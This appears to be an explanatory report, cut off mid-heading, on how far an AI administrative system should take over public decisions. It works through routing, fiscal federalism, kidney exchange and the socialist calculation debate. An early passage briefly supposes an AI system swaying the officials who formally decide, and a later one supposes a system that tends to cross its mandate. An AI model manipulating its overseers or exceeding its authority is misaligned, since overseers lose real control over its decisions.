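# How much of social coordination should an AI administrative system take on?

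## What would it mean for an AI to administer a society?

Social coordination means arranging many people's actions so that they work together. People do this through commands, general rules, prices, agreements and customs. Public administration is the part of this work that officials do day to day. Coglianese (2021), a scholar of administrative law, lists its common tasks as granting licences, issuing payments, adjudicating claims and setting rules. An AI administrative system is an AI system with authority to make or carry out decisions like these, which bind the members of a society or allocate resources to them. A few governments already use such systems for small tasks like renewing licences, and some have announced plans for much wider use.

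An AI administrative system's mandate is the set of matters on which it has authority to decide. A society would have to decide how broad that mandate should be and what to leave to individuals, families, associations and local governments. Legislatures have long faced a similar problem when they delegate work to expert agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on the American experience, in which Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it and must speak very explicitly when it delegates a question of major importance. The paper covers only whether AI systems should help write the rules for AI, but the idea of granting limited authority also applies to administering a society.

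Suppose a river town of several thousand people has a very able AI administrative system. The town council is considering a flood barrier that would keep the high street dry but push more water towards the towns downstream. It also has a bus timetable to revise. Two neighbours have fallen out over noise because one practises the drums in the afternoon, when the other, who works nights, is asleep. A woman is deciding whether to move her father, who has begun to leave the gas on, into a care home. Which of these matters should the system handle, and what would handling them involve?

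### Four degrees of delegation

"The AI runs the buses" could mean at least four things. In the mildest case, the AI gives advice. It studies the passenger counts and proposes a timetable, which the council adopts, changes or rejects. Ukraine's digital ministry is testing a similar arrangement for government decrees. According to Channel 24's *Майбутнє без помилок*, a Ukrainian news report, the software lists who stands to gain from a decree (the state, an industrial group, a particular business) in a table and rates the effect on citizens and firms as positive, neutral or negative. An official makes the final decision.

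A system that only advises is not, strictly, an administrative system, but it belongs on the scale because its advice can become the decision without any change in the law. For example, a council that has approved forty timetables in a row without reading them has delegated timetabling to the system, even if the council still has the formal authority to decide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, makes the general point that formal authority is an incomplete guide to practical influence, since a system may sway the person who holds the right to decide. It also argues that human approval protects little when the reviewer lacks the information, competence, time or practical power to refuse.

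One degree further on, the system carries out fixed rules. People have written these rules in enough detail that applying them takes little judgment, such as a bus every twenty minutes until seven and every forty after that. Automated tax processing is a common example. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025), a framework for the use of AI in government, classes it as government "through" algorithms, where software executes defined tasks under human supervision. It uses government "by" algorithms for arrangements that shift significant decisions to the system. Abu Dhabi's public services platform seems to sit near the modest end of this range. It renews certain licences and medical appointments before they lapse, without waiting for a request, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026).

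The next form of administration is case-by-case allocation, in which people supply a purpose and the system decides who gets what. Told to keep waiting times down within a budget, for example, the system might send an extra bus to the hospital this morning and take one off the station run. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) examines a more serious case, the American agency that oversees pipeline safety. The agency had explored using an ordinary statistical model, with a dozen or so variables picked by its analysts, to decide where to send inspectors. A machine-learning system, which finds its own patterns in data, could use hundreds of variables, including the pipeline operators' tax returns. It could also order a section of pipe to shut, and where the pipe has a remote valve, the order could take effect without human involvement. Coglianese and Lehr expect little legal resistance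 to automating the choice of inspection sites, since agencies have discretion there and some already pick sites at random. They are more concerned about the shut-off order because it settles the position of a particular party, under law that a court can review.

Their example of pilot licences shows the difference between applying a rule and judging a case. At present, an applicant who meets the written criteria gets the licence. A forecasting system could instead estimate how safe each applicant is likely to be, and grant or refuse the licence on that basis. Applicants could then no longer read the criteria beforehand and know whether they would get a licence.

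At the furthest degree, the system makes the rules. It decides what counts as adequate service, or whether the town should have buses at all and who should pay for them. The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* describes an algorithm that chooses, from among many possible rules, the one an agency embeds in law. Coglianese and Lehr offer a small real example from Los Angeles, which put sensors in its streets to feed a machine-learning system that sets the traffic lights. A red light is a rule for anyone who wants to drive through the junction at that moment, and no official can really explain why the system turned it red when it did.

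In 2017, Coglianese and Lehr thought that machine learning would need to be combined with other techniques for anything much more complex than a traffic light, because a rule involves value judgements as well as predictions. Caputo, writing in 2025, treats AI systems as capable of the research, analysis and writing that governance consists of, so drafting is much less of an obstacle than it was. But someone or something still has to make the value judgements, such as how to weigh a pensioner's trip to the shops against ten minutes of a commuter's time.

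These degrees overlap. A system that decides ten thousand cases by its own criterion has in effect made a rule, even if nobody published it. Coglianese and Lehr also consider a regulation that states only that an algorithm will keep setting the standard, which they think might violate the duty to give reasons. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) draws a single distinction, between an AI that defines a legal norm and one that guides its implementation. The finer scale is more useful here because "implementation" covers both checking a form and deciding which of two families gets a flat.

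### Subject, degree and scale

The degree of delegation is one of three dimensions of "how much". The others are subject, such as buses, floods, quarrels or care, and scale, which is the size of the group that a single decision covers, from a person or a household through an association, a town or a state to the whole world. The three can vary separately. A system might have full rule-making power over only one bus route, or it might just advise on an entire country's tax system. Noise can come under a national decibel limit, a town by-law, or a settlement binding only two neighbours, and at each scale the system might advise, apply, allocate or legislate.

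For this reason, a single figure for how much a government has delegated can mislead. The United Arab Emirates aims to move half of its government sectors and services to agentic AI (systems that can plan and carry out a series of steps themselves) within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister describing the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". In WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026), the target has become operations and services "supported by" agentic AI. Both targets are 50 per cent, but they could be two degrees of delegation apart.

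Job titles are no better a guide to how much an AI administers. WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) reports that Albania's prime minister installed an AI called Diella as minister for public procurement in September 2025, to root out corruption in government contracts. The appointment establishes the subject and scale of Diella's role but not how much of the work it does, and the avatar's speech to parliament promised to help human beings rather than replace them.

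### Centres, spillovers and local knowledge

Under central planning, one decision-maker decides what many people or units will do or receive. Under decentralisation, each decides for itself, and prices, agreements or customs coordinate these decisions, well or badly. Most government lies somewhere between. A speed limit, for example, is one decision that applies to everybody, but drivers still choose where to go. So a system with the power to make rules need not be a central planner, while a system that only decides individual cases might become one if it decides enough of them.

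Many arguments about where a decision should be made depend on spillovers and local knowledge, which tend to support opposite answers. A spillover (economists also say externality) is the effect of one person's or place's decision on others who had no part in it, such as the water that the barrier sends downstream. Spillovers are the usual reason for moving a decision up to a body that answers to everyone the decision affects. Local knowledge is what people know of their own circumstances, and it is the usual reason for leaving a decision where it is. For example, the daughter knows that when her father says on the telephone that he has eaten, he has not. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can act on it but cannot fully state it. Caputo observes that American agencies must invite public comment on their proposed rules, and that the people a rule affects are likely to have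 local knowledge the agency could use. But a comment procedure can collect only what people manage to put into words. How much this limits a far more attentive listener than any agency is an open question. So is the point at which a higher body may step in at all, which the principle of subsidiarity addresses.

### One program or one decision-maker?

Organizations that use the same AI software can still be separate decision-makers. Suppose the river town and the next town downstream license the same AI model from the same supplier, and each instructs its copy to protect that town. The river town's copy recommends the barrier. The lower town's copy calculates how much deeper the water would then stand in the lower town's streets and recommends going to court. The two towns still have a dispute to settle, even though they use the same model.

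Conversely, a dozen different programs, each running some part of the valley's affairs, amount to one decision-maker if a single office sets their objectives and can overrule any of them. Whether control is centralized depends on whose purposes a decision serves and who can change it without outside permission. Shared software still creates problems, because every copy may make the same mistake on the same day, and a supplier that can alter all the copies at once holds a kind of central power, whether or not it meant to.

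### Why the river town's four problems differ

The barrier is large and hard to remove, and its effects reach beyond the town, so a decision that is excellent for the town could be a poor one for the valley. The timetable affects thousands of people, most of them slightly. Much of the relevant information can be counted, and a bad timetable lasts only until the next revision. In the noise quarrel, the facts that matter, such as who was rude first and what each could put up with, are mostly known only to the two people involved, who must go on living side by side under whatever settlement results. Even complete information might not settle the question about the father, because part of what his daughter is deciding is what she owes him, and he has a say of his own. Arguably, a correct answer from outside would be the wrong kind of thing to give her.

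The four also overlap. If the night worker is afraid of the drummer, leaving the two of them to sort it out lets the drummer decide. Wanting to join the care home's waiting list is one family's business, but the list may be public, and its order allocates places among many families. Whether the daughter can visit in the evenings may depend on the last bus.

### A competent and well-meaning system

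The rest of this report assumes that the system is competent and means well. It pursues the purposes its mandate sets, conceals nothing, and reasons from the information it has at least as well as the best human official would. This assumption is generous, but a hostile or incompetent system should administer nothing, so discussing one would not help settle how much a good system should take on.

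The assumption also solves fewer problems than it may appear to. Caputo, following the literature on agencies, distinguishes two problems that arise between a legislature and the expert body it creates: information asymmetry, where the expert knows things its overseers do not, and preference divergence, where the expert drifts from its public purpose. Good intentions remove preference divergence, but they leave gaps in information, including on the system's side, since even a well-meaning and brilliant system is a stranger to the daughter and her father. Good intentions also don't give the system unlimited time or computing power, or make the residents of a valley agree about what they want.

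The assumption will fit some actual cases of delegation poorly, because some real systems were plainly bad at their work. It has to be dropped altogether when the question is who sets the limits of the mandate and whether those limits can hold, because a limit has not been tested if it has only applied to systems with no tendency to cross it.

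## When does one decision for everyone beat many separate ones?

The strongest case for central coordination applies even when people are sensible and well informed. If they each choose what is best for themselves, they can end up with a worse result than another one open to them, because they have no reason to consider how their choices affect others. A coordinator that looks at all the choices together can sometimes find the better result. The gain varies a great deal from one problem to another, but in some simple cases it can be calculated exactly.

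### Two roads

Suppose everyone in the river town drives to the same city each morning by one of two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road is narrow, and its travel time is proportional to the number of drivers on it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it and 60 if all of them do. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) credits the example to the economist Arthur Pigou, who published it in 1920.

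The short road never takes longer than the long road's 60 minutes, so every driver takes it, and they all spend 60 minutes on the way. If a share x of them took it and the rest took the long road, the average journey would be 60(1 − x) + 60x² minutes, which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers would then take 60 minutes and the other half 30, for an average of 45, and nobody would be worse off than before. But an even split will not last by itself, because anyone on the long road can save almost half an hour by switching. Drivers who switch consider their own time but ignore the spillover, which is the delay they cause to everyone already on the short road.

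Computer scientists call the ratio between the two averages, here 60/45 or 4/3, the price of anarchy. *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) proved that this ratio is at most 4/3 in a road network of any size, as long as the delay on each road increases linearly with its traffic.

The two roads also illustrate the proof. Suppose the traffic pattern that drivers settle into is halved on every road. Total travel time is then at least a quarter of what it was, since half as many drivers each take at least half as long. (In the example it is exactly a quarter, or 15 minutes when averaged over the whole town.) Roughgarden and Tardos show that no other pattern for half the traffic has a lower total. They also show that each driver put back adds at least as much to the total as one journey takes in the full pattern, which is 60 minutes here. Putting back the missing half therefore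 adds at least half of the original total. This brings the total to at least three quarters of the original, so even a perfect coordinator can save at most a quarter of the time that drivers spend when they choose for themselves.

A town can use this to work out the most travel time a traffic system could save before building one. In real cities the maximum may be lower. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate for Singapore that puts the ratio's upper limit between 1.11 and 1.22. Even at 1.22, perfect coordination would save only about 18 per cent of travel time.

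This result depends on delay rising in a straight line with traffic. If the delay on the short road rose with the fourth power of its traffic, the road would stay quick until it was nearly full and then jam. Drivers choosing for themselves would still average 60 minutes, but the best split would average about 28. As the curve gets steeper, the ratio between these two averages grows without limit. Adding a road can also make journeys slower. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a network, discovered by Dietrich Braess in 1968, in which every journey takes an hour and a half until someone adds a shortcut that takes no time at all. Every driver then has a reason to use it, the roads leading to it fill up, and every journey takes two hours. Closing the shortcut would fix this, but someone looking at only one road is unlikely to think of it.

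The town can produce the even split without telling drivers where to go. It could charge a toll on the short road that drivers value at 30 minutes of their time, then give the money back. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) considers a cruder tool, which only slows roads down, and counts the delay as part of the loss. This tool can still remove the whole loss in Pigou's example if the short road becomes slow only when more than half the drivers use it. The threat of delay then keeps the other drivers away, so nobody suffers it. Across all networks of two parallel roads, the method cuts the worst possible ratio from 4/3 to about 1.19.

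Adding road capacity is another substitute for central control. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that drivers who choose their own routes spend no more time in total than perfectly coordinated drivers would spend on the same roads with twice as much traffic. So where roads behave like simple queues, doubling the capacity of every road and letting drivers choose keeps total travel time at least as low as central control of the original roads would.

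### Two towns

The drivers all want a short journey, but people in different towns often want different things, and this is the starting point of the classic economic argument for local control. The economist Wallace Oates set out the argument as his decentralisation theorem in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) summarises its conditions: people differ in the public services they want, people with similar wishes live near one another, there are no spillovers between places, and services don't get cheaper at a larger scale. Under these conditions, local governments that each choose their own level of a service do better than a central government that provides the same level everywhere. The theorem does not depend on central officials being selfish or lazy. *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities* points out that the classic literature assumes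 officials are benevolent, much as this report assumes that the AI means well.

Suppose the river town wants 2 weeks of mosquito spraying each summer, and the next town downstream, which has a marsh, wants 6. Each town loses points equal to the square of the gap, in weeks, between what it wants and what it gets, so it loses 1 point if the spraying is one week off and 4 points if it is two weeks off. Mosquitoes also fly between the towns, so each week of spraying in one town gives the other s points.

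If each town chooses for itself, one sprays for 2 weeks and the other for 6, and both ignore the benefit to their neighbour. The towns do best together when each sprays s/2 weeks longer than it wants to, because at that point one more week would harm the town as much as it helped the neighbour. Local choice falls short of this by s²/4 in each town, or s²/2 in total.

Now suppose a central authority must set one level for both towns. Its best choice is 4 + s/2 weeks, which is two weeks too many for the river town and two too few for the marsh town. Each town loses 4 points, for a total of 8. The uniform rule therefore beats local choice only if s²/2 is more than 8. This requires s to be more than 4, so a week of spraying must be worth more to the neighbouring town than the 4 points a town loses by being two weeks out.

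But an AI administrative system need not treat the towns alike. Suppose it aims for the best level in each town but misjudges each town's wishes by a typical (root-mean-square) error of e weeks. It then loses e² points in each town, or 2e² in total, and it beats local choice whenever e is less than s/2. The table shows the points lost compared with the best result.

| Benefit to the neighbour (s) | Each town chooses | One level for both | Tailored, error of half a week | Tailored, error of a week and a half |
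|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The top row shows Oates's theorem, that nothing beats local choice when there are no spillovers. In the next row the spillover is modest, and a uniform rule would lose four times as much as local choice, while a tailored rule with an error of half a week would lose only a quarter as much as local choice. So a spillover far too small to justify one rule for everybody may still justify central decisions that differ from place to place. But a system whose typical error exceeds two weeks would do better to give both towns the same amount.

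Much of the classical case for local control therefore rests on the assumption that central rules are uniform. Wallis and Oates, in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, state this as a fact about how governments behave, writing that centralised decisions "typically involve relatively uniform levels of consumption". Governments have had good reasons for uniformity, including that separate rules for every place take work to write and invite suspicion of favouritism. An AI could write separate rules with little effort, though people might still suspect favouritism. Tailoring the rules to each town removes this part of the case for local control. But the system may not learn the towns' wishes well enough to keep e small, and people may value choosing for themselves, which the points do not measure.

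The calculation also favours the councils by assuming that they know exactly what their residents want. If councils make errors too, of a typical size d and in no particular direction, the system does better whenever e² is less than d² + s²/4. A council that sets one level for a whole town is also applying a uniform rule, on a smaller scale. For services that can differ from street to street, a system that tailors them could therefore weaken the case for letting the town decide, just as it weakens the case for a uniform national rule.

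The centre would need to know the wishes of only one town if it set just a minimum of 2 + s/2 weeks and let either town do more. The river town would then spray for the right length of time and the marsh town would stay at 6, which halves the loss from local choice for every value of s in the table. *Tobin Meets Oates* arrives at a similar design for a different reason. When people care that everyone has enough of a particular service, a central minimum with local top-ups can be more efficient than any other system the paper analyses.

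Bigger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central control, either. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* shows that when local governments would spend more on a service than the central government would, a rise in spillovers can benefit residents more under local than central control. This is because each town gets part of the benefit of its neighbour's higher spending.

### Kidney exchange

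Oates's theorem sets aside the savings from scale, but these are the main reason kidney exchange is one of the clearest successes of central matching. Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but has an incompatible blood group or tissue type. OPTN's *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy*, from the American national transplant network, describes the basic solution, in which two such pairs exchange donors so that each patient gets a compatible kidney. Hospitals also arrange three-way swaps, and chains that begin with a donor who wants nothing in return. The more pairs there are in the pool, the more of these combinations a computer can find.

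American hospitals acting separately missed many possible transplants. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, found that 62 per cent of exchange transplants involved patients and donors from the same hospital. These internal exchanges often gave a kidney from an easy-to-match donor to an easy-to-match patient, when the same donor could have made more transplants possible in a wider pool. Hospitals had reason to keep exchanges internal. They paid most of the costs of joining a national programme but received only a fraction of the benefits, and the programmes did not properly reward them for entering the donors who would help most. Many joined but contributed little. *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program (KPDPP)* (2013) records that 128 transplant centres had joined the national pilot, but only 79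 had entered even one patient-donor pair.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that fixing these failures would increase exchange transplants, then about 800 a year, by 30 to 63 per cent. The two remedies would be to require hospitals to take part, or to cover their costs and give them credit for each patient or donor they enter, based on how many extra transplants that entry makes possible.

Exchange has since grown. In 2024, 23.4 per cent of the 6,419 living-donor kidney transplants in the United States, or about 1,500, came through exchanges, according to the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. Exchange matters most to sensitised patients, whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil* reports that exchange accounted for a fifth of all adult living-donor transplants in the United States in 2021, but half of those in sensitised patients.

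In Britain, which has a national scheme, 164 of the 874 adult living-donor kidney transplants in 2024/25 were paired or pooled, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025). Forty-eight per cent of the patients registered with the scheme have received a transplant, and 72 per cent of the transplants identified by the matching go ahead. The results also show the limits of a larger pool. Between 2021 and 2025, 57 per cent of the patients with the fewest antibodies received a kidney through the scheme, but only 3 of the 96 with antibodies to practically every donor did.

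Kidney paired donation suits a central system for three reasons. First, the participants broadly agree on the goal, which OPTN/UNOS's *Proposal for a National Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) Pilot Program* gives as the largest possible number of living-donor transplants. Second, the reports are standard, since a blood group means the same thing in every hospital. Third, the computer chooses only among combinations of registered pairs that medical tests show to be possible. The daughter's decision about her father has none of these features. The river town's bus timetable more or less has the last two, but its passengers disagree about the goal.

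Even in kidney exchange, people had to settle the details of the goal. *Economic Evaluations of Kidney Paired Donation, ABO-Incompatible Kidney Transplantation, and Maintenance Dialysis* reports a Dutch analysis in which matching to maximise transplants gained 2.11 years of life, adjusted for health and discounted over time, while matching to maximise healthy years gained 2.33. UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated* describes how American officials revised the points that determine who takes priority, giving less weight to a perfect tissue match and no longer favouring donors and patients from the same area. The software could apply either set of points but could not determine which was fairer.

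The success of central matching is also limited evidence for a single centre, because enlarging a pool that is already big enough adds little. Agarwal and colleagues found that the United States could support two or three national programmes at close to full efficiency, so there would be little to gain from forcing every hospital into one. A very large hospital may be able to manage alone. *Innovative strategies in kidney paired donation* describes one that carried out 135 exchange transplants in 2024, not far short of the British total, although about a fifth of its patients already had a compatible donor.

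### Problems without a local solution

A hospital that matches only its own patients still saves some of them, but in other problems a place that acts alone achieves almost nothing. Suppose 100 countries each decide whether to clean up their factories. Cleaning up costs a country 3, and each country that refuses adds 1 to the costs of every country, including its own. Whatever the others do, a country is better off by 2 if it refuses. So they all refuse, and each bears a cost of 100 instead of the 3 it would have borne if all had cleaned up. The price of anarchy here is more than 33, compared with at most 4/3 on the roads with straight-line delays, and it rises with the number of countries.

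Climate change has roughly this structure. A country pays for its own emissions cuts, but the whole world shares the benefit. Better local knowledge does not help, because even a perfectly informed country would find it cheaper not to cut.

In an epidemic, infections spread from town to town. A town that closes its schools early can bring its cases close to zero and then see them rise again because the next town waited. Closing schools disrupts the town immediately, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere who never learn that they would have fallen ill. If every town waits until its own hospital fills, they all act too late.

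A shared river is harder to manage than mosquitoes in one respect, because only one town is harmed. Each town gains from the other's mosquito spraying, but the river town's flood barrier diverts water onto the lower town, which gains nothing from the barrier and cannot send the water back. Unless the towns can reach a deal, a body that answers to both has to decide how much water the barrier may divert.

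Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, in a survey of research on federal systems, observe that countries are still decentralising their public finances, even though environmental crises and globalisation seem to require the opposite. These trends can be compatible, because the part of a problem that has no local solution is often small. For the climate, that part is total emissions and each country's share of them. For an epidemic, it may be the infection level at which every town must act. For the river, it is how much extra water a town may send downstream. A limit on that would still let the river town choose between a lower barrier, a flood meadow and raised doorsteps on the high street.

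## Can one system learn what it would need to know?

In the mosquito example, a system that tailors its decisions to each town beats local choice only if it makes small errors about what the towns want. In the socialist calculation debate, economists argued for decades over whether a government could learn enough to plan a whole economy. That is a far wider mandate than running a town's buses, but several of their arguments also apply to smaller mandates.

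### Calculation without prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns all the means of production and gives everyone coupons for consumer goods. People would trade these goods, and smokers, for example, would settle how many cigarettes a cigar is worth. The state could watch these trades and adjust what it makes. But coal, machines and factories would have no prices, because the state would own them all and nobody would trade them.

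Mises thought this would make it impossible to choose sensibly between methods of production. A society can decide without calculation that it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil. Deciding whether to get power from a river or from a bigger coal mine is much harder, because each project takes years and uses labour and materials that could go elsewhere. In a market, a builder can add up the costs in money. The price of steel reflects what other users would pay for it, so a builder who cannot make a profit learns that other people have better uses for the steel. A planner without prices has only quantities, such as tonnes of steel and hours of labour, and no common unit for comparing them.

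Mises also described the limits of his argument. The head of a household can manage without prices because he can follow all the work from start to finish. Prices also leave out whatever nobody trades. A calculation of a waterworks' profit cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except as lost tourist trade. The argument therefore counts most against a system that would replace the markets in land, materials and equipment. A system that runs the river town's buses inside a market economy can still look up the price of diesel.

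The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set prices without a market. The board would announce a price for each material and tell factory managers to treat it as fixed. It would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up, until supply matched demand. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange argued that computers had made this process unnecessary, since a machine could solve all the equations in less than a second. Mises Wire's *Allende’s Central Planning Machine* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Even if a computer could handle so large a calculation, people might not be able to supply the numbers. The centre would have to find out what everyone wants and what every factory can do, whereas the planning board only had to notice shortages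 and surpluses.

### Two readings of Hayek

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that nobody has all these numbers in one place, or ever could. If planners knew everyone's wishes and all the available means, he wrote, the rest would be a matter of logic. But the knowledge is scattered, and much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of a machine standing idle, and another makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty ships. Official statistics cannot convey this knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision.

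Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else, and the makers of the substitutes adjust too. Almost none of them need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

The essay supports two arguments, which people often treat as one. The transmission argument is that the knowledge exists but is too scattered, short-lived and hard to put into words for a central authority to collect in time. The discovery argument is that much of the knowledge does not exist until people choose, compete and try things. Most of Hayek's examples, like the idle machine, fit the transmission argument. But near the end he wrote of a process by which people acquire knowledge as well as communicate it, and he gave discovery much more emphasis in his later work on competition.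 In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu (2023) also reads the 1945 essay as being as much about creating information as about using it.

AI weakens the transmission argument much more than the discovery argument. Sensors, phones and long conversations can gather facts that no ministry could have collected in 1945, and a machine-learning system can pick up patterns that people act on but cannot describe. If a seat on the river town's bus is empty, the system can detect that at once. But if the town has never had a night bus, the system can't collect the answer to whether people would use one, because nobody knows yet. It can forecast demand, perhaps very well, but the town will find out only by running the bus.

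### Know-how that official categories miss

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described what can happen when a government acts on the little it has recorded. Officials simplify a place to understand it from a distance, then change the place to match the simplification. One of his main examples is German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Foresters measured woods by the timber they would yield, and replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first crop grew very well. Later ones did badly, partly because clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had harmed the soil. Villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which had appeared in the timber tables.

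Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for the practical know-how that people gain from long experience of a particular place or trade. He pointed out that workers can bring a business almost to a halt by following its rules exactly, because their ordinary work depends on many adjustments that nobody has written down.

An AI could fix one cause of the foresters' mistake. Their tables had few columns partly because clerks had to fill them in by hand, while a modern system could track every tree and much of the wildlife around it. But the tables were also narrow because the state wanted timber, and better measurements would not have changed that. *AI won’t fix central planning*, by the Cosmos Institute (which trains and funds AI builders), makes a similar point about training data. A bank might record what a borrower said and whether he repaid the loan, but not his handshake or his pauses. Whoever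 chooses what to record judges what matters, and the system learns from the resulting data. Recording more reduces this problem, but the system, or the people who direct it, must still decide which of a thousand columns to act on.

### Headquarters and local managers

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses a mathematical model of a firm to work out when AI would favour central control. In the simplest version, the firm has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Either headquarters owns both cafés, which is the centralised arrangement, or each manager owns one. Contracts cannot cover everything, and the owner of a café decides whatever the contracts leave open.

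Each party first makes an investment that a contract cannot specify, such as a manager's effort to learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. The parties then produce and divide the proceeds. In the model, each party's share is its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join. The managers cannot work together without headquarters. Each party bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit, so they all tend to invest too little. The better arrangement is the one that gives them stronger reasons to invest.

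The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of just hers. It is at least 1. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that she could still produce in her own café without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an extra unit of her effort is worth 1 when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. The three parties can join in six orders. In two, she joins last, and her effort adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining three, she joins before headquarters, so she is on her own.

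If headquarters owns both cafés, her effort brings her λ/6 from the order in which she joins it second, and nothing from the orders in which she is alone, since she has no café. If she owns her café, it brings her 1/6 and α/2 instead. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to invest if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces a larger total surplus whenever this condition holds. If a manager could produce half as much alone (α = 0.5), coordination would have to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. If she could produce nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

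The next result formalises the transmission argument. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, and she cannot pass that knowledge on. When headquarters deals with one manager, it gains nothing from owning the other café, because the person who knows how to run it is absent. The multiplier λ therefore doesn't affect the comparison. A manager gets 1/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers, while headquarters has the same reason to invest either way. So local ownership is better as long as a manager can produce something on her own.

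Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can make this knowledge transferable. It can digitise old records, learn an expert's habits from transcripts and eye movements, and find patterns no one had noticed. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the earlier condition applies again, and central ownership is better if λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

Their last result is about limited attention. Let there be N similar managers, and suppose headquarters can process information about only K of their units. Central ownership is then better if

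λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The factor N/K appears because central ownership takes away the independence of all N managers, but coordination produces gains only in the K units headquarters can track. With two managers and full capacity, the formula again gives 1 + 3α. The table shows how large λ must be in an organization with 100 units.

| Units headquarters can process (K) | No local autonomy (α = 0) | Half (α = 0.5) | Full (α = 1) |
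|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

If managers could produce half as much alone, raising capacity from 50 units to 100 would lower the threshold from about 3.0 to about 1.5. A firm in which coordination doubles the value of effort would then meet the condition for central ownership, which it did not meet before.

Each threshold is a sufficient condition, so a λ below it does not show that local ownership is better, because the investment that headquarters makes might still make central ownership better. The thresholds also concern only the size of the surplus, not who receives it, whether the managers would rather run their own cafés, or how central ownership affects political power, which the chapter discusses separately. Finally, the model uses the same λ for any combination of units, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call a strong assumption.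 Flood barriers in two towns, for example, need far more coordination if the towns are on the same river.

The model has no estimates of λ or α for any real organization, so it is most useful for comparing one kind of decision with another. The river town's barrier has a high λ because its value depends heavily on what the other towns build. The neighbours quarrelling over the drums lose almost nothing by settling the matter without the centre, and linking their settlement to other people's quarrels would add little, so α is close to 1 and λ is barely above it. Even a system with unlimited capacity would fall well short of the threshold of 2 in their case.

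### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's main evidence comes from American retailing, where companies have used computers for forty years to move decisions from local managers to headquarters. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock and how much.

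Large chains have also taken over much of the market. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. They also cite research showing that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger.

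This fits the model, but most of it happened before modern AI, and big chains have other advantages, such as the power to demand lower prices from suppliers. The retail cases are also unusually favourable to central control. Till receipts record most of what the managers of a biscuit chain need to know, and a bad batch costs little. The Mrs. Fields system took over decisions from shop managers, but customers could still walk past the shop. Because they had that choice, headquarters could learn from sales what they wanted. A town that assigns people to care homes would learn much less from seeing that all the beds are full.

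### If local people get the AI too

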